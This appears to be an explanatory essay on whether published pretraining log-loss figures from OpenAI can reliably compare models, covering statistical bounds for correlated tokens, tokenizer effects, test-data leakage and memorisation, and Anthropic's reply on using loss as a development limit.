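On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log loss of its base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on one fixed held-out set from OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

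How accurate such figures are depends on the number of independent examples, and tokens from one file are not independent. A model that finds a file's first half unusually hard will probably find the second half hard too. If D files contain T tokens each and the losses of any two tokens in a file have correlation ρ, the average has the same variance as an average over

DT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. With 10,000 files of 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.1, ten million tokens are worth about 99,000. However long the files are, the number never exceeds D/ρ. For a guarantee that makes no assumption about ρ, we should treat each file's average loss as one example, so n is 10,000. Even that may be too many for a single codebase, where files share authors and copied functions.

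OpenAI's held-out set is small by its own admission, according to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. To see what size would be needed, suppose it had those 10,000 files, and that all 13 models were smoothed as above and fixed without using the set. The finite-class formula with δ = 0.05 then gives

16.8 × √(ln(26/0.05) / 20,000) = 0.30

which is more than the whole fall from 0.99 to 0.76. Treating all ten million tokens as independent would give 0.009, but nothing justifies that.

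Most of the 0.30 comes from the width of 16.8, which a file's average loss will hardly ever approach. Maurer and Pontil's *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) gives an inequality whose main term depends on the sample variance. If the standard deviation between files were 0.3, this inequality would guarantee an accuracy of 0.038 for all 13 models. That is enough to confirm the overall fall, but not a change of 0.022 in a year. Comparing two models file by file could be more accurate, because a file that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

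Another guarantee, from *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), treats each token as a data point. It compares each token's loss with the loss expected at that position, given all the preceding text. These differences average out even when the tokens depend on each other, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences gives 0.009 again. But this bounds the error only for new next tokens after the same preceding texts, not for the new files a developer usually wants to know about.

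Log loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model assigns the whole file the same probability. That would raise GPT-4's loss of 0.91 by 0.10, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A larger sample would not remove this kind of error.

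### Test text in the training data

If developers used earlier scores to design later models, the figures above no longer hold, and the bounds for reused test sets apply instead. If the held-out text was in the training data, no bound on sampling error applies.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested how much of 200 books from a common training dataset open-weight models had memorised. The amount varied greatly between books and models, but in extreme cases a model could reproduce an entire book almost word for word. The model's log loss on such a book is close to zero and is a poor guide to its loss on a new book.

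Even a small leak of test data into training data matters when the differences between models are small. If 5% of a test set has leaked and the model's loss on that part falls from 0.9 to nearly 0, the average loss falls by about 0.045, as much as two years of progress at the rate before 2026. Private code is less likely to leak than public text, but a company may train its own models on its code, and copies of its functions may exist elsewhere. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage into training data as reasons for dropping a widely used public programming benchmark.

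Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. Developers who want to enforce such a limit could reduce the risk of leakage by scoring each model on text written after they collected its training data. But the test set would then differ between models, and a lower loss might only mean that the newer text was easier to predict.
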